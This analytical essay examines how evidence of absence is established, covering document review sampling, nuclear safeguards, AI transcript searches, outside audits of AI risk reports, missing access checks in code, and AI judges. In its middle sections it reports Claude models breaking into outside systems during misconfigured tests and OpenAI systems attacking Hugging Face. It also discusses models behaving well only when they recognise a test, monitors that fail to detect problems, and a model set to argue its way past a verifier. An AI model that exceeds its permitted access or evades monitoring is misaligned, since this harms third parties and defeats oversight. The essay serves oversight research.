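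Suppose the software discards 900,000 documents, and a sample of 3,000 of them contains six relevant ones. The elusion rate is about 0.2%, which suggests that the search missed around 1,800 relevant documents. If the search found 20,000 relevant documents, it caught 92% of the total, but if it found only 2,000, it caught 53%. When relevant documents are rare, a poor search can therefore have a low elusion rate, and a side that reports only that rate may make its search look much better than it was.

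Even if the sample contains no relevant documents, the upper bound from the rule of three is 0.1% of the pile, or 900 relevant documents, and one of those could be a memo that decides the case.

The people who read the sample may also want to find nothing in it. In an American lawsuit over the price of chickens, the court adopted a protocol in 2018 that mixed 2,000 discarded documents with 1,000 that reviewers had already coded, half as relevant and half as irrelevant. An expert then judged all 3,000 without knowing which group each came from. Comparing the expert's judgments with the earlier coding also gives an estimate of how often the first reviewers were wrong, which is u in the formula above.

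### Nuclear material that a state has not declared

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons. For the material that a state has declared, inspectors have a list and can sample from it. They also know how much would have to be missing to matter, because the agency treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb. If a store holds 200 canisters with 2 kg each, a state that empties whole canisters must empty four. The agency's approximate formula for the number of canisters to check is

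k = n(1 − β^(1/m))

where β is the acceptable chance of missing all m empty canisters. For an even chance of finding one, the inspectors check 32 of the 200, and for a 90% chance they check 88. The state could instead take 40 grams from every canister. Then any canister would reveal the theft, but only to an instrument that can detect a loss of 2%.

An undeclared store isn't on any list, so inspectors can't draw a sample that might include it. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the agency's inspectors verified Iraq's declared material while the country pursued a secret enrichment programme, partly at the site they were inspecting. In response, the agency drew up the Additional Protocol of 1997. States that adopt it must describe much more of their nuclear industry, including uranium mines and the manufacture of certain equipment, and give inspectors access to more places.

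If a state has both this protocol and a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force, the agency can conclude that *all* the state's nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. Otherwise the conclusion covers only declared material. The agency bases the wider conclusion on finding no indication that the state diverted declared material or had undeclared material or activities, so it treats the lack of such indications as evidence of absence.

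The strength of that support depends on how likely the agency would have been to find something. The agency compares the state's declarations with satellite images, trade data, scientific publications and information from other governments, and inspectors take swabs that can reveal traces of enrichment or reprocessing. To stay hidden, a secret plant has to be consistent with all of this evidence. The agency typically spends years evaluating a state before it first draws the wider conclusion, and in recent years it has done so for only a little over half of the states that have both agreements. Nobody can give a precise probability that the method would detect a secret site, because nobody knows how many it has missed.

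### An incident outside the transcripts searched

For AI developers, transcripts of what their models did serve as ledgers. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of such transcripts that went wrong. During security tests, Claude models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet, and they broke into other organisations' systems. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have had internet access, and reported three incidents in July.

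An AI agent that helped search for the relevant transcripts missed some of them. Anthropic noticed this in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR, and found a fourth incident among the missed transcripts. A random sample of the original 141,000 transcripts could not have revealed this incident because it was not in that set.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed these and found the same four incidents but no others as severe or worse.

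That is much better evidence than the first search, but it leaves about 472 million transcripts that Claude didn't review. An elusion test would check a random sample of them. If a sample of 30,000 were all clean, we could be 95% confident that fewer than one in 10,000 of the unreviewed transcripts were bad, but that could still mean as many as 47,000. Even if 1,000 of them contained a serious incident, the sample would have only about a 6% chance of including one. Sampling can therefore show whether the first scan fails often, but it is unlikely to find a fifth incident.

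Finding the four known incidents again is a useful check on the scan, similar to planting flaws. But a scan that catches each incident only 47% of the time would still catch all four about one time in 20. The four were also alike because they all came from tests built by the same partner, so finding them is weak evidence of how well the scan detects other kinds.

### METR's review of the claim that risk was low

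In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. It had previously called that risk "very low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

Anthropic's claim that unknown severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" rests on four weaker ones. Anthropic considers such misalignment unlikely given its experience with earlier models, and separately unlikely given its tests of the current ones. It considers it "somewhat unlikely" given its experience with adversarially designed training, and likewise given the specific processes used to train these models. Four modest pieces of evidence can support a strong conclusion if they don't all fail for the same reason. A model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test could undermine several of them together, and Anthropic lists such awareness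 among the limitations of its argument. Anthropic also claims that "Threat modeling is sufficient", in effect that its list omits no important path to catastrophe.

Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the internal version of this argument for METR in October. Anthropic had engaged them before announcing closer access for outside evaluators and could have vetoed publication. They made minor changes after Anthropic commented and kept all their conclusions.

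The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. Because of these examples, Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would therefore have been too confident in the monitoring, even if everything in that version was true.

The blog post on the changes mentions an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that guard against chemical and biological misuse, which Anthropic had not noticed earlier. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz discusses a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. The absence of bad behaviour in a monitoring log is not evidence about agents that the monitors never covered.

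Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was still that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that the report's methods would have detected a higher risk.

These views are consistent, because a catastrophe requires a model that is both disposed to cause one and capable of it. If a capable model is unlikely, the risk is low whatever the evidence about disposition. But a report that would probably have reached the same verdict had the risk been higher gives readers little reason to change their minds. Reassurance based on limited capabilities also weakens as models improve, so the argument will have to depend more on the claims that METR found poorly supported.

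In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR reached a similarly mixed verdict. It agreed that catastrophic risks were low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public report described AI's speed-up of research as "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly exceed it. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement was defensible, but it left out how close the estimate was to two.

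### What outside assessors may see

Anthropic and OpenAI both announced closer access for outsiders in late 2026. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR staff would get "employee-like access" and publish their risk assessments. Six METR employees have company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require some redactions but can't veto their conclusions, as Boero reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

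Employee-like access can still be incomplete. To study how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, METR received benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and time with researchers, Brinsa writes. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models themselves.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had also promised employee-like access in September. The programme in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, announced on 16 November, is narrower. It involves METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with its own subject. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes "scoped rules of access", and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat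 Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes its terms in more detail.

| Assessor at OpenAI | What it may examine | What OpenAI may keep out of the published report |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, six people for four months | Selected models and training checkpoints, relevant training data, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour | Confidential information, including evidence for the conclusions, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable |
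| Transluce, for six weeks | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected evaluations and many transcripts | Intellectual property and other non-public information, and all results about internal-only models |

Apollo Research will assess four claims. Three are absence claims: training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' controls, strong tests don't elicit subversion, and models haven't attempted it during internal use. The fourth is that the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable. If it weren't, finding no such reasoning would be weak evidence for the other three claims.

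Which records assessors can sample matters as much as how many they can read. Checking flagged behaviour can show that an alarm was false but not that the monitor missed something, just as tracing ledger entries back to invoices can expose a false entry but not a missing one. To find what the monitor missed, assessors need to choose their own sample of transcripts that no monitor flagged. METR's agreement with OpenAI comes closest to allowing this. METR will study OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from scores on its attempts. It will set its own priorities, sample checkpoints and records from the run, and look for failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. But OpenAI chose the run, so a clean result won't extend to other runs.

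An assessment's domain also includes the period it covers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught the incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

Critics focused on what OpenAI's assessors could not access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo Research's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more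 employees, that no standards for such assessments exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

Von Arx's objection is especially strong for absence claims. Employees' messages are the closest thing an AI company has to a warehouse's delivery notes. People wrote the messages for other purposes, so they may mention a problem that is missing from the safety documents.

### Redaction

Companies have serious reasons to hold some evidence back. Anthropic argues that some information could help malicious actors and that other details, such as those about computing power and training, are commercially sensitive. In the research study, it told METR that the redactions were meant to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but maintained that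 the details could show other laboratories how to go faster. If the worry is that AI development is moving too fast, publishing those details could make the problem worse.

The objection to redaction is that readers have to trust a report they could otherwise check. METR said that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, for three reasons. Competitors learn about each other's safety methods mainly from public documents. Outside scientists, who gain less from rapid progress, can challenge the industry's conclusions. Readers can also judge the evaluators' work, which makes it harder for a company to rely on friendly evaluators. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, accepts that some redaction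 is unavoidable and notes that the team didn't publish its prompts or code.

McCandlish's argument justifies withholding a method that speeds up research. It is a much weaker reason to withhold examples of monitoring failures, unless they would help somebody exploit the same weakness. The rule against redacting a finding merely because it is unfavourable is meant to separate these cases, but a finding can easily be both unfavourable and confidential, and readers can't tell why it was removed.

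Assessors can reduce the damage from missing evidence by disclosing what kind is missing. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, no other redacted information was important to its conclusions. This is itself a claim that something is absent, but METR had seen the redacted material and didn't work for the companies that removed it. Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI declined and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It will also give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least one body outside the company's management will see them, though the public won't.

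Apollo Research also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Readers may then suspect that the missing statement was unfavourable, since OpenAI would usually gain by confirming a favourable one. They can't be sure, because OpenAI might instead be protecting a trade secret, just as some of the silent software sellers had no certificate to show. The inference would be stronger if OpenAI had to give its reason to someone who could check it.

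## Finding missing checks in code review

A code reviewer usually has to work out from the code itself which checks an application should contain, because no second record lists them. An auditor looking for an unrecorded debt, by contrast, can compare the ledger with bank payments and suppliers' letters.

Duarte and colleagues compare two routes in the same file, both of which confirm that the caller has logged in. The first searches invoices and pastes the user's text straight into a database query, so the database can treat that text as part of the command, a flaw known as SQL injection. The second is the route described earlier, which returns any invoice whose number appears in the request.

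An injection flaw is a path from the user's input to the query, and every step of that path is in the code. A single rule, that input must never be able to change a query, covers this flaw in any application written in the same language, so a scanner can trace the path without knowing what the application is for. For the second route, a scanner could only flag every query that looks up a record by a number from the request, including the harmless ones. Semgrep produced 6,398 reports across the 30 vulnerable versions that Duarte and colleagues tested, and none described the known flaw.

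### What a diff leaves out

A diff that adds a route shows the function that answers the request, but the ownership check may be somewhere else. *Suspected Until Inspected* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) lists the places where applications put one: in the function itself, in a service it calls, in an annotation above it, in a query that returns only the caller's records, or in code attached to the router in another file. Some routes check only a parent object, such as a project, and rely on that for everything inside it. A reviewer who sees no check in the diff therefore can't tell whether it is missing. A change can also expose dozens of routes by deleting one line from the router's set-up, and the diff won't show which routes that line protected.

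An apparent omission is sometimes harmless, though how often depends on the code. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions*, Liu and Böhme (2026) ran their tool CREED, which reads one function at a time, on 50 functions with known flaws and reviewed the first finding for each. Thirteen were false alarms. In ten of those, CREED had correctly described how the function could go wrong, but the calling code or a guard that the function called prevented the problem.

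A check can also be present and do nothing. Yang and colleagues found a route in a business-intelligence platform that deletes personal access tokens, which programs use to log in. Before deleting a token, the code uses a permission library to check whether the caller may delete tokens belonging to a given owner. But it supplies the caller's own ID as the owner instead of reading the owner from the stored token, so the check always passes. The code then deletes whichever token the request named. Yang and colleagues showed this code to an AI model and asked for flaws, and it reported none. When they asked whether the deletion was restricted, the model cited the useless check.

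(Reviewers also lack a complete version to compare with, unlike the AI models in the benchmark AbsenceBench, which see a proposed code change alongside a copy with lines removed.)

### Ten callers that check and one that doesn't

If nobody has written down what an application should check, the rest of its code may show it. In 2001, Engler, Chen and colleagues, in *Bugs as Deviant Behavior*, used this idea to search the operating systems Linux and OpenBSD for errors. Their tool starts from templates such as "security check Y protects operation X", tries every pair of Y and X that fits, and counts how often the code follows each supposed rule. It then ranks the exceptions by

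z = (e/n − 0.9) ÷ √(0.9 × 0.1 / n)

where n is the number of times the operation occurs and e is the number of times the check comes first. The score measures how far the share of checked uses lies above 90%, in standard errors.

Suppose that eleven routes load an invoice, and ten of them first compare its account with the caller's. The eleventh produces a warning, with these scores for comparison:

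| Uses with the check | Uses without it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 999 | 1 | 10.4 |
| 100 | 1 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 10 | −8.9 |

Engler and colleagues read their warnings from the highest score down and stop when too many are false. The eleventh route scores only 0.1, so it could easily fall below that point.

The warning may also be wrong. The eleventh route might serve accountants who are supposed to see every invoice, or its check might be in the router. More worryingly, the majority can be wrong. If all eleven routes lack the check, there is no exception, so the tool reports nothing. If only one has it, the tool puts the supposed rule at the bottom of its list. Engler and colleagues note that testing the opposite rule too is often useful, but here that would produce a warning about the only correct route. They accept this risk because, in their words, "programmers are usually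 right".

The approach works well for rules that a large body of code mostly follows. One template was "the result of function F must be checked for failure". Applying it turned up 195 errors in the two systems, with 37 false alarms.

For some rules, one function that follows the rule is enough to show that another breaks it. An operating system must never directly read a memory address supplied by an ordinary program, because a malicious program could use this to take control. If one function handles an address with the special safe routines, the address is unsafe, and any related function that reads it directly is wrong. In one group of Linux functions that do the same job, 55 treated an address as unsafe and two read it directly. Any one of the 55 would have been enough to identify both errors. The same inference is less certain for ownership checks, because one route may check an invoice's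 owner while another is legitimately open to accountants.

Later tools compared pieces of code that were more alike. *Chucky* (Yamaguchi, Wressnegger and colleagues, 2013) points auditors to missing checks to speed up manual auditing. According to the documentation for a later version, the tool takes one function, finds others like it, and lists the conditions that each one tests. The function's score is the share of these neighbours that test the condition it most conspicuously lacks. If the neighbours of the eleventh route are the other ten, its score is 100%. Crix, from 2019, likewise compared similar pieces of code in the Linux kernel. But comparing code doesn't help find a missing check that only one route needs, such as a check on who may delete an access token when the application has a single route for that.

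### Asking what the developer assumed

CREED also looks for developers' assumptions, but uses an AI model to judge them by their meaning. The model infers what a function does and what the developer must have assumed, then assesses whether that assumption is reasonable and when it could fail. One function in Liu and Böhme's test cancels a payment after confirming that the payment is pending and belongs to the same site as the request. The developer apparently assumed that these checks were enough to authorize the cancellation, but one customer of the site could still cancel another's payment. CREED can detect this flaw without comparing the function with ten others.

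CREED correctly explained 39 of the 50 known flaws, and it stopped reporting 33 of those when it read the repaired function. The same AI model with extended reasoning and a simpler prompt explained 34. Liu and Böhme judged that 21 of the 50 flaws fit no general pattern that a conventional scanner could search for, and CREED explained 15 of them. A reader would have to go through 7.9 findings for each known flaw, although some of the other findings were real flaws too.

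Some rules can't be inferred from general knowledge of security. For example, CREED missed a flaw that could be found only by knowing that a user without permission to download a file shouldn't be able to share it either.

These results also assume that somebody has already picked the right function. A reviewer of a whole application has to find it first.

### Reading every route

Duarte and colleagues' system, ABSENTIA, first maps the application. One AI agent identifies the framework, the database and how the application decides who may see which records. Two more agents independently work out which expressions mark a route, a value from the request, a permission check or a database query. A program then searches the code for all those expressions and links the matches to their routes.

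Next, an agent reads the code behind each route in turn and follows a procedure called *invariant falsification*:

1. It lists the properties that the route should guarantee, such as "an invoice is returned only to the account that owns it".
2. It finds the code that is supposed to enforce each property.
3. It tries to describe a request that the route would accept although the property forbids it.

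A finding has to include the property, the relevant lines and a request that violates the property. This gives a reviewer something specific to check, as a critic does by naming an input on which a program fails.

To find out which part of the method helped, Duarte and colleagues tested the parts separately:

| Method | Known flaws found | Reports per application | Reports that an AI verifier confirmed |
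|---|---|---|---|
| Agent without direction | 3 of 30 | 6 | 74% |
| Agent sent to every route | 18 of 30 | 119 | 41% |
| Agent sent to every route, with invariant falsification | 19 of 30 | 77 | 51% |

Nearly all the improvement came from sending the agent to every route. The agent without direction had up to 200 turns but used 59 on average, and in 24 of the 30 runs it stopped because it considered itself finished. Its reports were usually correct, but that doesn't help an overseer find what it overlooked.

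The main effect of invariant falsification was to reduce the number of reports by a third. It is unclear whether it also made them more accurate. A security researcher who checked a sample without seeing the verifier's answers confirmed 42% of the sampled reports made with invariant falsification and 43% of those made without it.

Duarte and colleagues also ran ABSENTIA on the repaired version of each application. It no longer reported 17 of the 19 flaws, but it still reported the other two, which the developers had also fixed.

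Of the 11 flaws ABSENTIA missed, eight were on routes that an agent had read without noticing the problem, and three were on routes missing from the map. A stronger AI model found 22 of the 27 flaws on mapped routes, up from 19, but when it repeated the mapping, it recovered none of the three missing routes. Better reading can only help so much, because it can't catch flaws on unmapped routes. If there is a 50% chance of a flaw before the review, a clean result from a perfect reader with the same map would still leave a 9% chance of one, compared with 27% for ABSENTIA.

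Repeating the search doesn't help much either. On the eight smallest applications, a single run found 68% of the flaws on average, and five runs together found 75%.

Reading each route cost about $0.20, so reading all 200 in the application would cost around $40. But the reviewer might receive about 77 reports, roughly half of them wrong, and have time to read only 20 routes. ABSENTIA rates most of its findings as highly certain, so the ratings are little help in deciding which reports to read first.

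### Clearing a route only when the code supports it

An overseer of an absence claim cares most about the routes that a tool doesn't report. ABSENTIA drops a route when an AI model classifies the route's checks as adequate, and the access-token example shows how that classification can be wrong. In Yang and colleagues' tool, FLINT, the model may flag any access to a record as needing a check, and FLINT accepts the flag automatically. But if the model reports that a check exists, it has to cite the line, and a conventional program then tests the claim.

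The program traces where each value in the check came from: the logged-in caller, the request, a stored record or a fixed constant. It also follows every path through the code to see whether the check comes before the access. It accepts a check only if

- the check concerns the logged-in caller,
- it concerns the record that the request selected,
- the request fails or returns nothing if the caller doesn't pass, and
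- the permission is strong enough, so that permission to read a record doesn't allow the caller to delete it.

In the access-token example, the program finds that none of the values in the check came from the stored token, and rejects it.

FLINT also compares related routes, as the older tools did. If at least two related routes enforce a stricter check on the same type of record than the route under review, FLINT asks the model to look at that route again. This exposed a flaw in a plug-in for the messaging platform Mattermost, where users had to own a comment to edit or delete it but not to restore it.

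Yang and colleagues found 112 previously unknown flaws in 44 of 57 popular applications and confirmed each with a working attack. The code had no check at all in only 40 of these cases, and in 41 it checked the wrong record.

They also compared FLINT with other methods on 69 routes, each before and after developers fixed a flaw. All the methods below used the same AI model, and the two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, could read the whole application. The last column applies Bayes' rule to the rates in the table, for a reviewer who starts out thinking a flaw as likely as not:

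| Method | Flagged before the fix | Flagged after the fix | Probability of a flaw if the method reports none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI | 97.1% | 22.9% | 4% |
| Claude Code | 91.9% | 12.3% | 8% |
| FLINT | 85.2% | 27.2% | 17% |
| Model's claims about checks, mostly taken on trust | 71.0% | 36.9% | 31% |
| Model asked directly for flaws | 46.7% | 11.1% | 37% |

Testing the model's claims clearly works better than trusting them. But the coding agents did even better, and on this evidence a reviewer should be more reassured when the agents find nothing than when FLINT finds nothing. Yang and colleagues also developed FLINT while running it on these routes, which probably inflates its results. On 41 flaws that the researchers had discovered themselves, FLINT pointed to the right line in 28 cases and the agents in 21 and 23.

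The agents' success also supports Duarte and colleagues' explanation for why undirected agents do badly. These agents knew which route to examine and flagged more than nine in ten of the flawed routes. Duarte and colleagues' agent had to choose where to look in a whole application and found one in ten flaws. The models and flaws differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

FLINT has an advantage if someone is trying to mislead the reviewer. Yang and colleagues gave it 2,926 false claims about checks, each citing real code, and none got it to clear an access known to be unguarded. They also told an AI model to get past FLINT with any argument it could find. On its first attempt, the model got three of 34 known flaws cleared. Yang and colleagues closed the loopholes it had used, but found a few more in later rounds. A misleading comment in the code could still make the model that lists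 accesses overlook one, and FLINT never judges an access that isn't listed.

### Reviewers who don't see what isn't there

In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) tested whether people notice missing checks. They asked 146 people, most of them professional developers, to review about 140 lines of code for managing employees' holidays. Each version lacked a check on the user's input. One put the input straight into a database query, which allowed SQL injection. The other never checked that an amount wasn't negative, so a user could benefit by entering a negative one.

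Of the 80 reviewers who were given the version with the injection flaw, 52 found it. Only 14 of the 66 who were given the version with the missing limit found that flaw. Both flaws had the same cause, but many developers would recognize the injection flaw from textbooks, while noticing the missing limit required imagining a negative number. If code has a 50% chance of containing the flaw and a reviewer finds nothing, that probability falls to 26% for the injection flaw but only to 44% for the missing limit.

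Braz and colleagues then told the reviewers that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what it was, and let those who had missed it look again. This time, 13 of 28 found the injection flaw and 7 of 52 found the missing limit. So 45 of 66 people never found the missing limit, even when they knew the code had a vulnerability. Some said they had mistaken another planted bug for the vulnerability.

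A second experiment, reported in *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022), tested instructions and checklists on 150 reviewers. The code had two flaws: it wrote users' details to an error log, and it protected passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break.

| Instructions | Found the logging flaw | Found the MD5 flaw |
|---|---|---|
| None about security | 1 of 33 | 7 of 33 |
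| Look for security problems | 19 of 41 | 25 of 41 |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 16 of 35 | 20 of 35 |
| The same, with a 7-item checklist for this code | 19 of 41 | 28 of 41 |

Asking people to look for security problems raised the odds of finding a flaw about eightfold. Neither checklist significantly improved the odds further, even though both included items about the two flaws.

Lists may still help reviewers find missing checks. The second experiment tested them only on flaws that were visible lines, in 160 lines of code that reviewers could easily read in full. Its checklists named kinds of problem to look for. In an application with 200 routes, a reviewer also needs a list of places to look, which made the difference for ABSENTIA. The warning in the first experiment suggests that telling people to concentrate on security will help less with a missing limit than with a familiar-looking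 flaw.

### What a judge would need to see

To accept that no ownership check is missing, the reviewer of the 200 routes would need four things from the developer:

| Evidence | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| A list of every route | ABSENTIA's map left out three of 30 flawed routes |
| For each route, every record that it reads or changes | In five whole applications, about 3% of the routes that FLINT cleared might contain an access that the model didn't list |
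| For each type of record, who may do what with it | The rule may exist only in the developers' heads |
| For each access, a check that meets FLINT's four conditions on every path | A check can look right and concern the wrong record |

The reviewer can check the list of routes against the one many web frameworks can print at startup. The rules about who may see what have to come from people who know the business, and the reviewer should get them in writing before looking at the code. Otherwise the reviewer may assume that an unguarded route was meant to be open to everyone.

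A program can do much of the remaining work, but not yet all of it. In the five whole applications, FLINT cleared 335 of 786 routes, or 43%. At that rate it would clear about 85 of the 200 and leave 115, when the reviewer can read only 20. Many of those 115 would have sound checks that FLINT couldn't verify. The developer could rewrite these routes to fetch records through a query limited to the caller's own account, a kind of check that FLINT can often confirm. The reviewer could then read some of the routes that FLINT still can't clear, and a random sample of the cleared ones to see whether the lists of accesses are complete.

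## Whether AI judges notice what is missing

An AI judge can read all 200 routes, so it doesn't need to rely on what the developer chooses to show, but it can still overlook what is missing. An error of *omission* leaves out something required, so every word on the page may be correct, whereas an error of *commission* adds or alters something and leaves words that a judge can question.

### Deleted lines

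In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave AI models a document and a copy with about a tenth of the lines deleted, and asked which lines were missing. The documents were poems, number sequences and proposed code changes. A simple program could solve every task by comparing the two versions. The scores below are F1, which reaches 100% only if a model names every missing line and nothing else.

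| Model | Poems | Number sequences | Code changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-flash, with reasoning | 87.3% | 95.4% | 30.9% |
| Claude-3.7-Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7% | 96.0% | 40.0% |
| o3-mini, with reasoning | 65.0% | 78.1% | 38.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3% | 57.5% | 36.2% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 4.9% | 21.9% | 17.3% |

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and much better ones have appeared since. The leaderboard on the website for *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* has the same Gemini and Claude models at the top, so it doesn't show what current models can do.

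The models found inserted lines far more easily than missing ones. When Fu and colleagues added lines from the Harry Potter books instead of deleting any, three of the models scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code changes. They did 56.9% worse on average when lines were missing. Part of that difference may come from the choice of lines, since a sentence from Harry Potter stands out in code.

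Models also tended to do worse when fewer lines were missing, which is discouraging for an overseer worried about a single missing check. Reasoning before answering improved scores by only 7.9% and took about 8,000 extra tokens (word fragments), more than the average task contained.

Fu and colleagues suspect that language models miss deleted lines because of *attention*, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier parts of a text, since a deleted line leaves nothing to draw on. To test this, they put a marker reading "missing line" at each gap. Scores rose by 41.9% on average, and Claude-3.7-Sonnet's score on code changes, without reasoning, went from 35.7% to 64.9%.

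But the marker also shows where each gap is, which would help a human reader too. There is also evidence that attention can register some absences. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) describes a feature inside a model that is suppressed by the word "twitter", so the feature's activity partly encodes the absence of that word. Noticing that a particular word is absent may be much easier than noticing that something unspecified is missing.

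### A missing fact in a clinical note

AbsenceBench is unusually easy in one respect, because it gives the judge the complete version. Most judges have to work out what a complete version would contain. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested judges on this task using notes of medical consultations. AI scribes now draft such notes for clinicians to sign, and a companion study, *One note in three* (2026), argues that the volume of notes makes it hard for the signature to remain a real check. Companies therefore use AI judges to read the transcript and the note and flag problems.

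Fox and colleagues work for Composo, which builds tools for evaluating AI, and they recommend a pipeline they designed themselves. They published their data and prompts, and one of the judges that did badly in their tests is the one Composo uses.

They needed notes with an omission they could be certain of. Notes written by clinicians couldn't serve as the standard, because all 98 that they audited differed in some important way from their own transcripts. They did this instead:

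1. An AI model listed the facts that a complete note should contain, using only the transcript, and other models audited the list.
2. They repaired the clinician's note until it matched the list.
3. They removed one fact, and a panel of AI models checked that it was really gone.

Facts were hard to remove completely. Of the facts recorded in the notes, 32% appeared in more than one place, and only 71 of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact from a note passed the panel's check. The final test had 293 notes with one omission, 202 with one addition or alteration, and the 112 complete notes they came from.

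They tried eight judge designs, which differed in what the judge checked, how it answered and how often they asked it. "Faithful" below means the transcript supports everything in the note. The columns for commissions and omissions show how often the judge rated the flawed note below its complete version, with ties counting as half. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Judge checks that the note is | Answer | Times asked | Commissions | Omissions | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged |
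|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | Yes or no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Faithful | Yes or no | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Faithful and complete | Yes or no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Faithful and complete | Yes or no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Faithful | 0 to 10 | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Faithful | 0 to 10 | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
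| Faithful and complete | 0 to 10 | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Faithful and complete | 0 to 10 | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

As expected, judges told to check only faithfulness ignored omissions, but asking about completeness barely helped. The yes-or-no judges then flagged about 40% of the notes with an omission and about a third of the complete ones, so the question mostly made them flag more notes, whether or not anything was missing.

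Rewording the instructions didn't help much either. The prompt for Composo's own judge contained the line "omissions are NOT errors". Deleting that line barely changed the score on omissions, which went from 0.518 to 0.505. Telling the judge to report omissions raised the score to 0.556. Fox and colleagues also ran an optimiser called GEPA, which repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that score better. None of its improvements held up on consultations that weren't used in the optimisation.

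All these judges ran on one model, with reasoning switched off and answers capped at 1,024 tokens, to match companies' budgets. Fox and colleagues repeated two of the designs on a Gemini model. The gap between commissions and omissions remained, but one design flagged about 20% of the notes with an omission and at most 3.6% of the complete ones, so the results for single notes depend on the model.

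### Listing the facts and checking each one

One of the optimiser's prompts was to list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. This prompt worked much better when the judge had a reasoning budget, because without one it had no room to carry out these steps.

Fox and colleagues had independently built a pipeline that does this in separate steps. One model lists the facts in the transcript without seeing the note. A second drops the unsupported facts and grades how serious it would be to omit each remaining one. A judge then decides, for each fact, whether the note records it. The pipeline flags the note if any fact graded critical is missing. This replaces the question "is anything missing?" with about 38 specific ones, such as "does the note record the clindamycin allergy?".

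The last two columns below apply Bayes' rule for a reader who starts out thinking an omission as likely as not.

| Judge | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged | Probability of an omission if flagged | If not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best scored design of the eight | 8.3% | 6.5% | 56% | 50% |
| Pipeline | 24.6% | 2.7% | 90% | 44% |
| Single prompt with reasoning | 36.9% | 6.2% | 86% | 40% |
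| Single prompt, critical omissions only | 58.9% | 6.2% | 90% | 30% |

A flag from either of the new methods is good evidence that something is missing, but the absence of a flag is still weak evidence that nothing is missing. The pipeline costs $0.45 a note and identifies the missing fact, while the single prompt costs about $0.05 and returns only a score.

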